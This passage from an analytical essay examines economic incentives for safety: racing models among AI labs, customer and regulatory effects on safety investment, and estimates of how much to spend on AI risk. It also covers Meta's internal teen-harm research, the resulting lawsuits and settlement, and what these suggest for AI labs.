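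The objection refutes the claim that labs must race whatever the risk. But its conclusion depends on the values that decision-makers assign to W and D. A lab leader who thinks success would be as good as doom would be bad has reason to hold back only if the risk of doom reaches 50 percent. A stag hunt also still has a bad equilibrium in which both sides build. If one side builds, the other's best reply is to build too, for the reason Dziuda gave. Tan makes a similar reply to an earlier paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation is stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan thinks this result applies to players who have not yet started racing, and that the race has already started.

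Two models by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh partly settle the dispute, because they let firms watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, risk rises as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of a steadily advancing safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At moderate risk, firms may either race or keep pace with safety. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The two-lab example has the same three ranges, with boundaries at losses of about 78 and 462. Each side of the dispute is right for some levels of risk, and they disagree mostly about which level the industry faces.

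The other model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), concerns how much trust and visibility firms need to cooperate. A firm that stops developing can never start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If firms see each other's decisions immediately and know each other to be rational, they stop at a definite point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and follow. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, there are some equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If they trust each other too little, this happens in every equilibrium.

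Better monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Armstrong and colleagues also warn about information, but for a different reason. The teams in their model choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other, so they can only learn how close the race is. When firms can respond over time, they most need to know whether the other has kept to the agreement.

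It is hard to see from outside whether a lab is holding back, since labs develop models internally well before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay of this kind to their model of pacing and found that restraint becomes harder to sustain as the delay grows, because a firm that secretly breaks an understanding to hold back can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

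## Whether customers and rivals' imitation pay for safety

The racing models mostly leave out customers and employees. A lab has to sell its product and hire engineers, so being careful brings in money if buyers and engineers prefer a careful lab. In the two-lab example where each lab loses 50 in a catastrophe, suppose a careful lab wins customers and recruits worth R from a fast rival. If the rival is careful, going fast yields 49.5 − R, which is less than the 45 from being careful once R exceeds 4.5. If the rival is fast, being careful yields 8.5 + R, which beats the 25 from going fast only once R exceeds 16.5. A fairly small reward can therefore keep two careful labs careful, but it takes almost four times as much to make a lab slow down while its rival is racing.

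### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks these rewards for safety are strong. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top" and claims that a visibly careful firm pushes its rivals to become more careful.

The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), explains how this should work. Other labs can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals copy them to compete for staff. Published risk analyses also help the public oversee the industry. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A company that cared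 only about its own hiring would keep that information to itself, so the request is some evidence that Anthropic wants its rivals to improve, though it takes little effort and is also good publicity.

Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback, because a company in the lead can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. Suppose that without Anthropic, the industry would reach some dangerous capability in five years, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that Anthropic's example lowers this chance by 3 percentage points, and that each year of lost preparation raises it by 2 points. Anthropic's presence then makes the world safer only if it brings the date forward by less than 18 months. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy and says the company has often given up revenue or much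 of its lead for the sake of its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz points out that this weakens the case for leading.

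Amodei doesn't think the race to the top is enough by itself. In the same essay, he calls the commercial race to the bottom very real and proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on speed.

### Evidence from recruits, customers and rivals

The evidence about recruits comes mostly from Amodei, who has an interest in the answer. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it. Some people do make real sacrifices over such concerns. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety. But departures can also make a careless lab worse. If the most worried engineers all move to the most careful lab, fewer people remain at the others to object, and the total risk may depend most on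 the least careful lab.

Amodei claims only that a similar dynamic sometimes exists with customers. Business buyers have a reason to avoid a model that embarrasses them, but they also care about price. Mills reports that labs have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These can be cheaper, and some people consider them safer, so a customer who wants safety may not choose the lab that spends the most on it. Investors add pressure against safety, since OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations that Mills says they could justify only by offering better and better models.

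Imitation has the clearest public example. Amodei's September essay proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who leads the rival lab xAI, said Amodei was right but named no policy. Altman's reply shows that a rival will sometimes match a promise quickly, but not that it will keep the promise. Competition may not have been the reason for his reply, because the White House was also urging the industry to take similar steps at about that time. Evaluators are also cheap compared with delaying a product. Labs are likely to copy a practice when the recruits and goodwill it brings are worth more than it costs, which favours cheap practices.

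### One model provider and its business customers

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models the customer argument mathematically. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly.

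The game has four steps. The provider chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates its access fee separately, and after that decides how much safety training to add. Finally, the firms compete for customers. With convenient values for two of Tsoy's exponents, a firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + √n)

where n is the amount of safety data the provider collects, k is the amount the firm adds, b measures how much accidents cost the firm, and a covers everything that more safety data cannot reduce. The square root reflects diminishing returns to the provider's data, which is less relevant to any one firm's business. The firm adds data until the next piece costs as much as it saves, so it has a target for k + √n. If the provider supplies more, the firm adds correspondingly less, and total safety stays at the target until the provider alone exceeds it.

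Suppose five firms sell moderately good substitutes (γ = 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and takes business from its rivals. For each dollar the firm gains, its four rivals together lose about 57 cents, so the industry gains only 43 cents. The firm ignores its rivals' losses and aims for about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit.

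That is "too much" safety only from the firms' point of view. Their customers gain from lower prices, and the best level for firms and customers together is about 3.5 percent higher than the firms' target. When products are closer substitutes, the firms can exceed this level too. But stronger competition doesn't always increase safety, because it also reduces profits, and a firm that sells less saves less by preventing accidents.

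The provider, by contrast, does too little safety training, because the training helps all five firms and the provider's fees recover only part of the benefit. If it has enough bargaining power to get half the gains and charges a flat subscription, it recovers 50 cents of each dollar it saves the firms. Because those savings grow with the square root of the training data, it then collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. With a fee for each use, it recovers about 43 cents and collects 18 percent of the best amount. The firms would gain as a group by paying the provider to collect more, but each negotiates alone and would rather let the others pay.

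This shortfall doesn't always make the final product less safe. As long as the firms add to the provider's safety work, they bring total safety up to their target, but five firms each pay for training the provider could have done once. If enough firms use the model, the provider may do so much that the firms add nothing. The provider alone then determines the level of safety, which may be above or below what is best for the industry.

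In Tsoy's analysis, competition from other providers or open-weight models lowers a provider's fees but doesn't change how much it invests in safety, as long as it can still cover its costs. Making the provider share the firms' existing liability changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding liability beyond what already exists increases safety if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly cuts profits and may reduce investment in safety.

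Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. In the model, the amount of safety data firms aim for is proportional to the square root of the harm they pay for when an error occurs. If they pay for only a tenth of the harm and outsiders bear the rest, they aim for 32 percent of the safety data they would want if they paid for all of it. If outsiders bear all of the harm, the firms buy no protection against it.

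### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety, although a very strict one may drive firms to stop using the model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reached a different conclusion from a model with one developer of a general-purpose AI and one specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer builds in safety g, and the specialist then raises it to a final level S. A safer product brings in more revenue, which the two share. In the simplest case, with an equal split, their profits are

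developer: S/2 − g²
specialist: S/2 − (S − g)²

Without any rule, the developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25 to safety, so the product's safety, S, is 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.38. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist will still provide the full 0.38, because it earns a small profit by complying and nothing by leaving the market. The developer then earns 0.19 instead of 0.1875, so it stops investing in safety. The final product is about a quarter less safe than it would have been without the rule.

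| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

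A rule backfires in this way only if it applies to the specialist alone and sets a floor somewhat below the level of safety the two parties would have reached without it. It must also be the case that, without the rule, both parties would share the revenue and contribute to safety. A very low floor changes nothing, and a floor at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the floor is 0.49 and the parties can renegotiate their shares once they know the rule. The developer then takes 88 percent of the revenue, the specialist breaks even, and safety still falls to 0.49.

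Tsoy attributes the different findings to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost formula and leaving out competition among the firms and the details of bargaining. Timing also matters, because Laufer's developer settles its share of the revenue before doing any safety work, so doing less work doesn't reduce its share. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after the safety work, and customers pay less for a model that needs more safety training. Lawmakers should therefore worry most about a rule backfiring when it covers only the companies that use AI and their contracts don't tie the developer's pay to how safe its model is.

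In the example, when the rule covers both the developer and the specialist, safety doubles and both earn more. A promise wouldn't have achieved this, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less. The rule removes that option, so here too companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

### How much safety is worth buying

These models show the direction of the incentives, but they don't measure how far the labs fall short on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated how much society ought to spend, counting only the benefit to people alive today. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, Jones wrote the paper before joining Anthropic on leave from Stanford.

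US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones models the trade-off between the income people give up and how much spending it lowers the risk of extinction. Jones assumes that the risk arrives once, at the end of a set period, and that each additional dollar reduces it by less than the last.

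| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations | Best yearly spending if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% | 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% | 5.9% if the share is 20% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% | 7.2% if the part is 20% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | 8.3% if the value is $5 million |
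| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 | 10.2% if it is 20 years |

With the baseline inputs, Jones found that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mainly those in which the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

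The baseline result calls for spending more than the reduction in risk could be worth. Spending can remove at most half a percentage point of risk, which is worth $50,000 per person at $10 million a life, but 15.8 percent of $85,000 a year for ten years is about $134,000. The model seems to mix its units, valuing a life at 180 years of consumption but measuring income and spending by the decade, which makes a life count for ten times too much.

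Correcting this reduces the best baseline spending to zero, and spending on safety becomes worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The corrected model recommends spending about 8 percent of GDP a year at a risk of 5 percent, and about 16 percent at a risk of 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. For someone who accepts those estimates and expects the danger within a decade, the corrected model still supports very large spending. It also does so at a 1 percent risk for someone who gives some weight to future people. If they count for twice as much as people alive today, as in one of Jones's variations, the model recommends about 2.7 percent of GDP.

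Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, used a different method and reached a higher figure. They found that even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. But they compared a risky future with one in which that payment makes safety certain. Their figure is therefore the most that complete safety would be worth, and is of little use for deciding how much to spend on research that might fail.

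### What labs spend

Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend on AI safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The article gives a minimum of 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones's comparison with current spending is hard to check because the available figures measure different things.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, including studying and reducing them, informing the public about them and arguing for regulation. The phrase could refer to money, staff or computing power, so it can't be converted into a budget. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to safety research, but the pledge doesn't show how much it actually used. The 5 percent in Gan's racing model was an assumption.

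Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment "colossal" and cite a 2024 estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. That estimate covers the whole field but misses work that labs don't publish, and it counts a paper that took one student a month the same as one that used millions of dollars of computing power. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written with AI help, claims that safety spending is more than a thousand times too low, but it is weak evidence. The post puts Jones's recommendation at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, so its claim would mean that current spending is below $290 million a year at the low end of that range, or below $1.5 billion at the high end.

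Even a lab that disclosed its spending would have to decide what to count as safety. If it spent $1 billion on making its model follow instructions reliably, $200 million on testing for dangerous abilities and $50 million on safety research that it publishes, it could truthfully report a safety budget of $1.25 billion, $250 million or $50 million. The largest figure consists mostly of work that customers already pay for, while the argument about underprovision mainly concerns the testing and the published research.

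Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year. Jones's minimum for safety spending, $310 billion a year, is about 22 percent of that. Spending 5 percent of the total on safety would come to $70 billion a year, less than a quarter of his minimum. The average from his simulations, 8.1 percent of GDP, is about $2.5 trillion a year, more than the industry's entire forecast spending.

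Labs could not pay that much out of their research budgets, but Jones counts more than research as spending. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States "spent" about 4 percent of GDP, largely by giving up economic activity to save lives. By the same reasoning, the income a lab loses by delaying a dangerous model counts as spending on safety, although it would not appear in any safety budget.

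## Meta and the harms of social media to teenagers

Economic models show what a company has an incentive to do, but not what its managers do when their staff report a problem. The public record on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is unusually full because a whistleblower and then a series of lawsuits exposed the company's internal documents.

Instagram is free for teenagers, and Meta earns its money from advertisers. Because the advertisers are the buyers, harm to teenagers is an externality even though they use the product every day. Advertisers have no particular reason to pay more for an app that disrupts teenagers' sleep less.

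### What Meta's researchers found

Around 2019, Instagram's researchers held focus groups with 40 teenagers who struggled with problems such as low mood or poor body image. They also surveyed 1,296 teenagers in the United States and 1,309 in Britain, and asked users who had any of 12 problems whether Instagram made it better, worse or neither. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, published many of the results as the company's head of research. These are the answers from teenage girls who said they had the problem:

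| Problem | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 33% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | about 13% |

An internal slide reported the body-image result under the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The headline overstated the result, because the researchers had asked only girls who already had such issues. If, hypothetically, 30 percent of teen girls had them, a third of that group would be one in ten of all teen girls.

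The choice of denominator matters even more for suicide. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British users and 6 percent of the Americans traced the desire to kill themselves to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that this was only about 1 percent of everyone surveyed, which would be about 26 people. Both figures can be right because their denominators differ. A sample of 26 is too small to generalise from, but 1 percent would be 10,000 of every million teenage users.

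Raychoudhury also pointed out that the research recorded only what teenagers believed Instagram did to them, so it did not measure cause and effect. This is a fair objection to treating the slides as proof of harm, but it applies equally to Raychoudhury's main argument, that on 11 of the 12 problems more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

### What Haugen and Béjar added

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left the company in 2021, copied internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which reported the Instagram research that September. Six months earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health by connecting people. Most of the table is consistent with his claim, except for the body-image finding, which he did not mention.

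Raychoudhury denied that the company had hidden anything, and wrote that it had publicly discussed the strengths and weaknesses of social media for more than a decade. According to Raychoudhury, the slides highlighted the worst results because the researchers were looking for things to improve. The company released two sets of slides, with its own annotations, the day before a Senate hearing. Haugen's disclosures therefore revealed less about teenagers' health than about the company, which had asked its users a hard question and received one bad answer that nobody outside could have known about.

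Arturo Béjar added evidence about how often young users had bad experiences. He was an engineering director working on safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021. He testified to the Senate about his concerns in 2023 and testified again in August 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that several states brought against Meta. According to Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation*, he told the court that internal research showed young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed.

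Such a gap can arise even if every reported number is true. Suppose one post in a thousand is harmful and a teenager sees 300 posts a day. The company can truthfully report that 99.9 percent of the posts people see are harmless. But the teenager sees 2,100 posts a week, and if harmful posts appear at random, the chance of seeing at least one is about 88 percent. A survey asking users whether they had seen a harmful post that week would measure the second figure, which is the one a parent would want.

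Meta's public position on users' ages also differed from what it knew privately. Its rules bar children under 13, but its own estimates suggested that about 20 percent of American 11-year-olds and 30 percent of 12-year-olds were on Instagram. The states' lawyers showed these estimates in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'The young ones are the best ones'* (2026). The states said Meta had considered doing more to find these children and decided against it. Meta's lawyers answered that it would need data on children under 13 to train software to detect them, and that the law forbids it to keep such data.

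### How much harm social media causes

Outside researchers have not settled whether social media harms teenagers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that a team at the Oxford Internet Institute analyzed eight years of survey data on British teenagers and found very limited effects on the typical teenager's well-being. Feifer recounts in a newsletter that most of the teenagers in a 2020 study co-written by the psychologist Candice Odgers said that social media or phones harmed their mental health, but objective measures showed little or no connection. If teenagers are poor judges of what an app does to them, the reassuring survey results in Instagram's table are as doubtful as the alarming one.

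A small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm to some people. Suppose five out of 100 teenagers lose 10 points on a 100-point scale of well-being, and the other 95 gain half a point each. The average falls by only a fortieth of a point, although five teenagers are much worse off. The Atlantic's *No One Knows Exactly What Social Media Is Doing to Teens* (2024) describes research moving towards the view that the effect depends heavily on the person. Amy Orben, who co-wrote the Oxford study, told the magazine that the science was probably not precise enough.

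Social media companies hold the best data on whether their products harm teenagers. Writing about Instagram's survey, Lifehacker noted that outside researchers get much less detail than Facebook has, and that Facebook decides which questions to ask of its data and whether to release the answers. Meta can therefore cite scientific uncertainty in its defence while holding much of the information that could reduce it.

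### What came before each change

Meta did introduce protections for teenagers. Most of the large changes came close to a public or legal threat.

| Date | What Meta did | What had just happened or was about to |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Paused its plan for an Instagram for under-13s and released research slides | The Wall Street Journal's articles and a Senate hearing |
| December 2021 | Launched "Take a Break" reminders on Instagram | Senate testimony by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram |
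| September 2024 | Began moving teenagers into "Teen Accounts" with stricter default settings | The states' 2023 lawsuit and child-safety bills in Congress |
| August 2026 | Accepted default time limits, a night-time block and an outside auditor | A ruling in New Mexico and the second week of the states' trial |

The timing doesn't prove that pressure caused the changes, since a company of Meta's size nearly always has a hearing or lawsuit coming up. Raychoudhury credits the company's own research with many product changes, and some probably had no outside cause. Advertisers played little part. Their best-known boycott of Facebook, in July 2020, was about hate speech.

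The 2026 time limits apply by default, while Meta's earlier daily limit and "Take a Break" reminders worked only for teenagers who turned them on. The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement* reports that 1.1 percent of teenagers used the earlier daily limit, according to an internal document from a Los Angeles trial. Mosseri had publicly promoted "Take a Break", and lawyers for the states confronted him with an internal figure of 1.8 percent for its use.

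If a daily time limit cuts use by 30 minutes for each user who has it, an optional limit that 1.1 percent of users have would lower average use by about 20 seconds a day. A default limit that 80 percent keep would lower it by 24 minutes. A company would lose little advertising revenue by offering the optional version, and it could accurately say that either version gives families a daily time limit.

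### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. So the lawyers who sued over teenagers' mental health based their claims on the design of the apps, including endless feeds and videos that play automatically.

Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian, brought the first such case to reach a jury. She claimed that Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok had deliberately hooked her as a child and caused her anxiety, distress about her body and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms, had known of the danger and had failed to warn of it (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). Ten of the twelve jurors sided with Kaley on every question, according to Good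 Morning America.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million as punishment. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is too complex to blame on a single app. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

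Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so it takes in $4.2 million every 11 minutes. The threat came from the number of other plaintiffs. More than 3,300 similar lawsuits were pending in California's state courts by late May, and another 2,400 in federal court there, according to Reuters' *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit*. If all the state-court cases ended like Kaley's, which is unlikely, Meta would owe about $14 billion.

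The Kentucky settlement also suggests how large the companies' liability could be. A rural district with about 1,600 students had sought more than $60 million for the costs that social media imposed on its schools. Four companies paid it a total of $27 million, or roughly $17,000 per student. Meta's share was $9 million. About 1,200 other districts had similar claims. The case brought by Tucson's district, which has about 40,000 students, is due for trial in February 2027.

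On 24 March 2026, a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. After a second trial, without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta on 6 August to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treating the harm. He ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, the legal category that states have long used against polluters. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes Biedscheid comparing the platforms' effects to factory pollution, because the effects spread to families, schools, hospitals and the police. Factory smoke is also economists' standard example of an externality. Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as the right to clean air, and that young people in the state also use other platforms.

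Judge Biedscheid ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, and warnings and restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots. But the judge repeatedly cited Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech as reasons the court could not order changes to Meta's algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). A federal privacy law also prevented the judge from imposing stricter age checks on young children. Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) adds that the measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

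### A settlement that depends on Meta's rivals

Twelve days after the New Mexico ruling, a federal trial opened in Oakland, California. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing its apps to be addictive, hiding what it knew about the risks and collecting children's data illegally. An early estimate put the possible penalties at up to $1.4 trillion, according to NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). Meta's lawyers told the jury that the states had taken internal studies out of context, and that Meta had recognised the risks and tried to reduce them.

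On 26 August, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to the Daily Journal. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

Only about $12 billion of Meta's $17 billion settlement is guaranteed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta owes the other $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by comparable restrictions and payments. How strict some of the protections are also depends on those companies. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day, which would fall to one hour, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which would expand to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Only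 a parent can lift the limit or the block.

This adds a conditional commitment to an unconditional one, because if Meta alone limits teenagers to an hour, they can spend a second hour on TikTok. Meta then loses advertising revenue, and the teenagers sleep no longer than before.

The condition on the money is harder to interpret, because it gives Meta a reason to hope that its rivals refuse. Yet Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, publicly called on them to follow, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported. Meta may expect to gain more than $5 billion from restrictions on its rivals. Or, like Gonzalez Rogers, it may doubt that they will ever accept, in which case it would expect the call to cost it nothing.

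Meta will pay the settlement in yearly instalments, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. They would have seemed even smaller in advance. At a discount rate of 8 percent, ten equal yearly payments totalling $12 billion are worth about $8 billion at the time of the settlement and $4.7 billion in 2019, when Instagram's researchers were making their slides. A manager in 2019 who thought this outcome had a one-in-four chance would have put its expected cost at about $1.2 billion. Slow and uncertain liability therefore restrains a company much less than one would expect from the final sum.

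The settlement's effect on Meta's promises may matter more than the money. Meta must give an independent auditor access to its systems, data and internal documents. A court order also bars it from making misleading statements about its safety features, so a false claim about teenage safety in a press release would now breach that order. According to Mondaq, the attorneys general can enforce the order directly, without first proving a separate breach of consumer law.

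The deal has gaps, though. It does not restrict endless scrolling, and its time limit exempts direct messages and applies only for the first five years. Meta does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, although it must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have to rely on the attorneys general to read them well.

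### How outside researchers lost access

For a while, the large platforms voluntarily let outsiders study them. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, recalls in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that companies hoped outside researchers would help them find and prevent harm. No US law required the companies to give this access, and they later withdrew much of it.

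In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying how political advertisers chose their audiences. Their volunteers installed a browser tool that copied the advertisements they saw, and Facebook said this broke its privacy rules. In 2023 Twitter ended academics' free use of its data interface, which let outside software collect posts in bulk, and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking what spread on Facebook and Instagram.

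The companies could cite privacy or cost as reasons for withdrawing access, and sometimes those reasons were probably real. But a company gains most from withdrawing access when researchers are about to find something damaging, which is also when the public most needs them to have it. Opening the data was a costly signal while it lasted, but it didn't commit the companies to keeping the data open.

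The European Union's Digital Services Act replaced that discretion with a legal duty for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers who want to study systemic risks can apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and their plans for protecting the data. Once the regulator approves them, the platform must provide even unpublished data. It can request changes on grounds such as security or trade secrets, but it can't refuse because it dislikes the research question. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover. For Meta, that is about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue, as much as the guaranteed part of the American settlement.

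### What carries over to AI labs

AI labs also test their own products and decide what to publish. Belli argues that the main rules on AI testing, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, still rely largely on companies to assess themselves. Chatbots are also harder for outsiders to study than social media. Anyone can collect public posts, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so researchers must ask users to donate their conversations.

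The lawsuits also gave companies, including AI labs, a reason not to study whether their products hurt people. The states built much of their case on Meta's own studies and emails. A company that never does such studies has none to hand over, so liability for what a company knew can discourage it from finding out. Rules that require testing would remove the advantage of not knowing. Courts can also weaken it by asking what a company should have known, as they normally do in negligence cases.

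The law is probably tougher on AI labs than on social media companies in one important respect. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) write that most legal experts expect Section 230 not to protect a chatbot's answers, because they come from the company's own system. (Both writers sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions.) So the families now suing over chatbots may avoid an obstacle that shaped all the cases against Meta.

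AI labs' business model also differs from Meta's. Someone who spends twice as long on Instagram sees roughly twice as many advertisements. If a chatbot subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $5 to serve, the lab keeps $15, but only $10 if that person's use doubles. This weakens the lab's motive to hold people's attention but does not remove it, because subscribers who feel attached to a chatbot are less likely to cancel. Belli notes that OpenAI temporarily restored a retired model in 2025 after some users felt betrayed by its successor's less flattering tone. OpenAI also shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users, which makes part of its business more like Meta's.

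However, customers may have more power over AI labs than over social media companies. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but someone who distrusts a chatbot can switch to another without persuading anyone else to move.

The harms that most worry AI researchers would also reach court differently, if at all. Social media affected millions of teenagers over many years, so lawyers had thousands of plaintiffs and time to obtain documents. Even so, the settlement came seven years after the 2019 research. If an AI lab helped cause a pandemic, courts would have no such series of smaller cases to learn from.

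Differences between the companies also limit the comparison. Béjar's harshest testimony was about one person. He told the jury that "you just cannot trust Mark Zuckerberg with kids", according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*. Most frontier labs are younger companies with other founders, and several of them name safety as part of their mission. A company can easily state a mission, though, and Facebook had one too, about bringing people together. Still, Meta's conduct towards teenagers is much better evidence about Meta than about OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta also builds its own AI models, and it signed the White House Accord in September 2026.

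## Microsoft and the security of its software

Microsoft has a stronger commercial reason to prevent harm than Meta does. The companies and governments that buy Microsoft's software suffer directly when hackers break into it, while Meta's advertisers lose nothing when a teenager using its apps sleeps badly. Microsoft announced in 2002 and again in 2024 that security comes before everything else.

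### Why software makers neglected security

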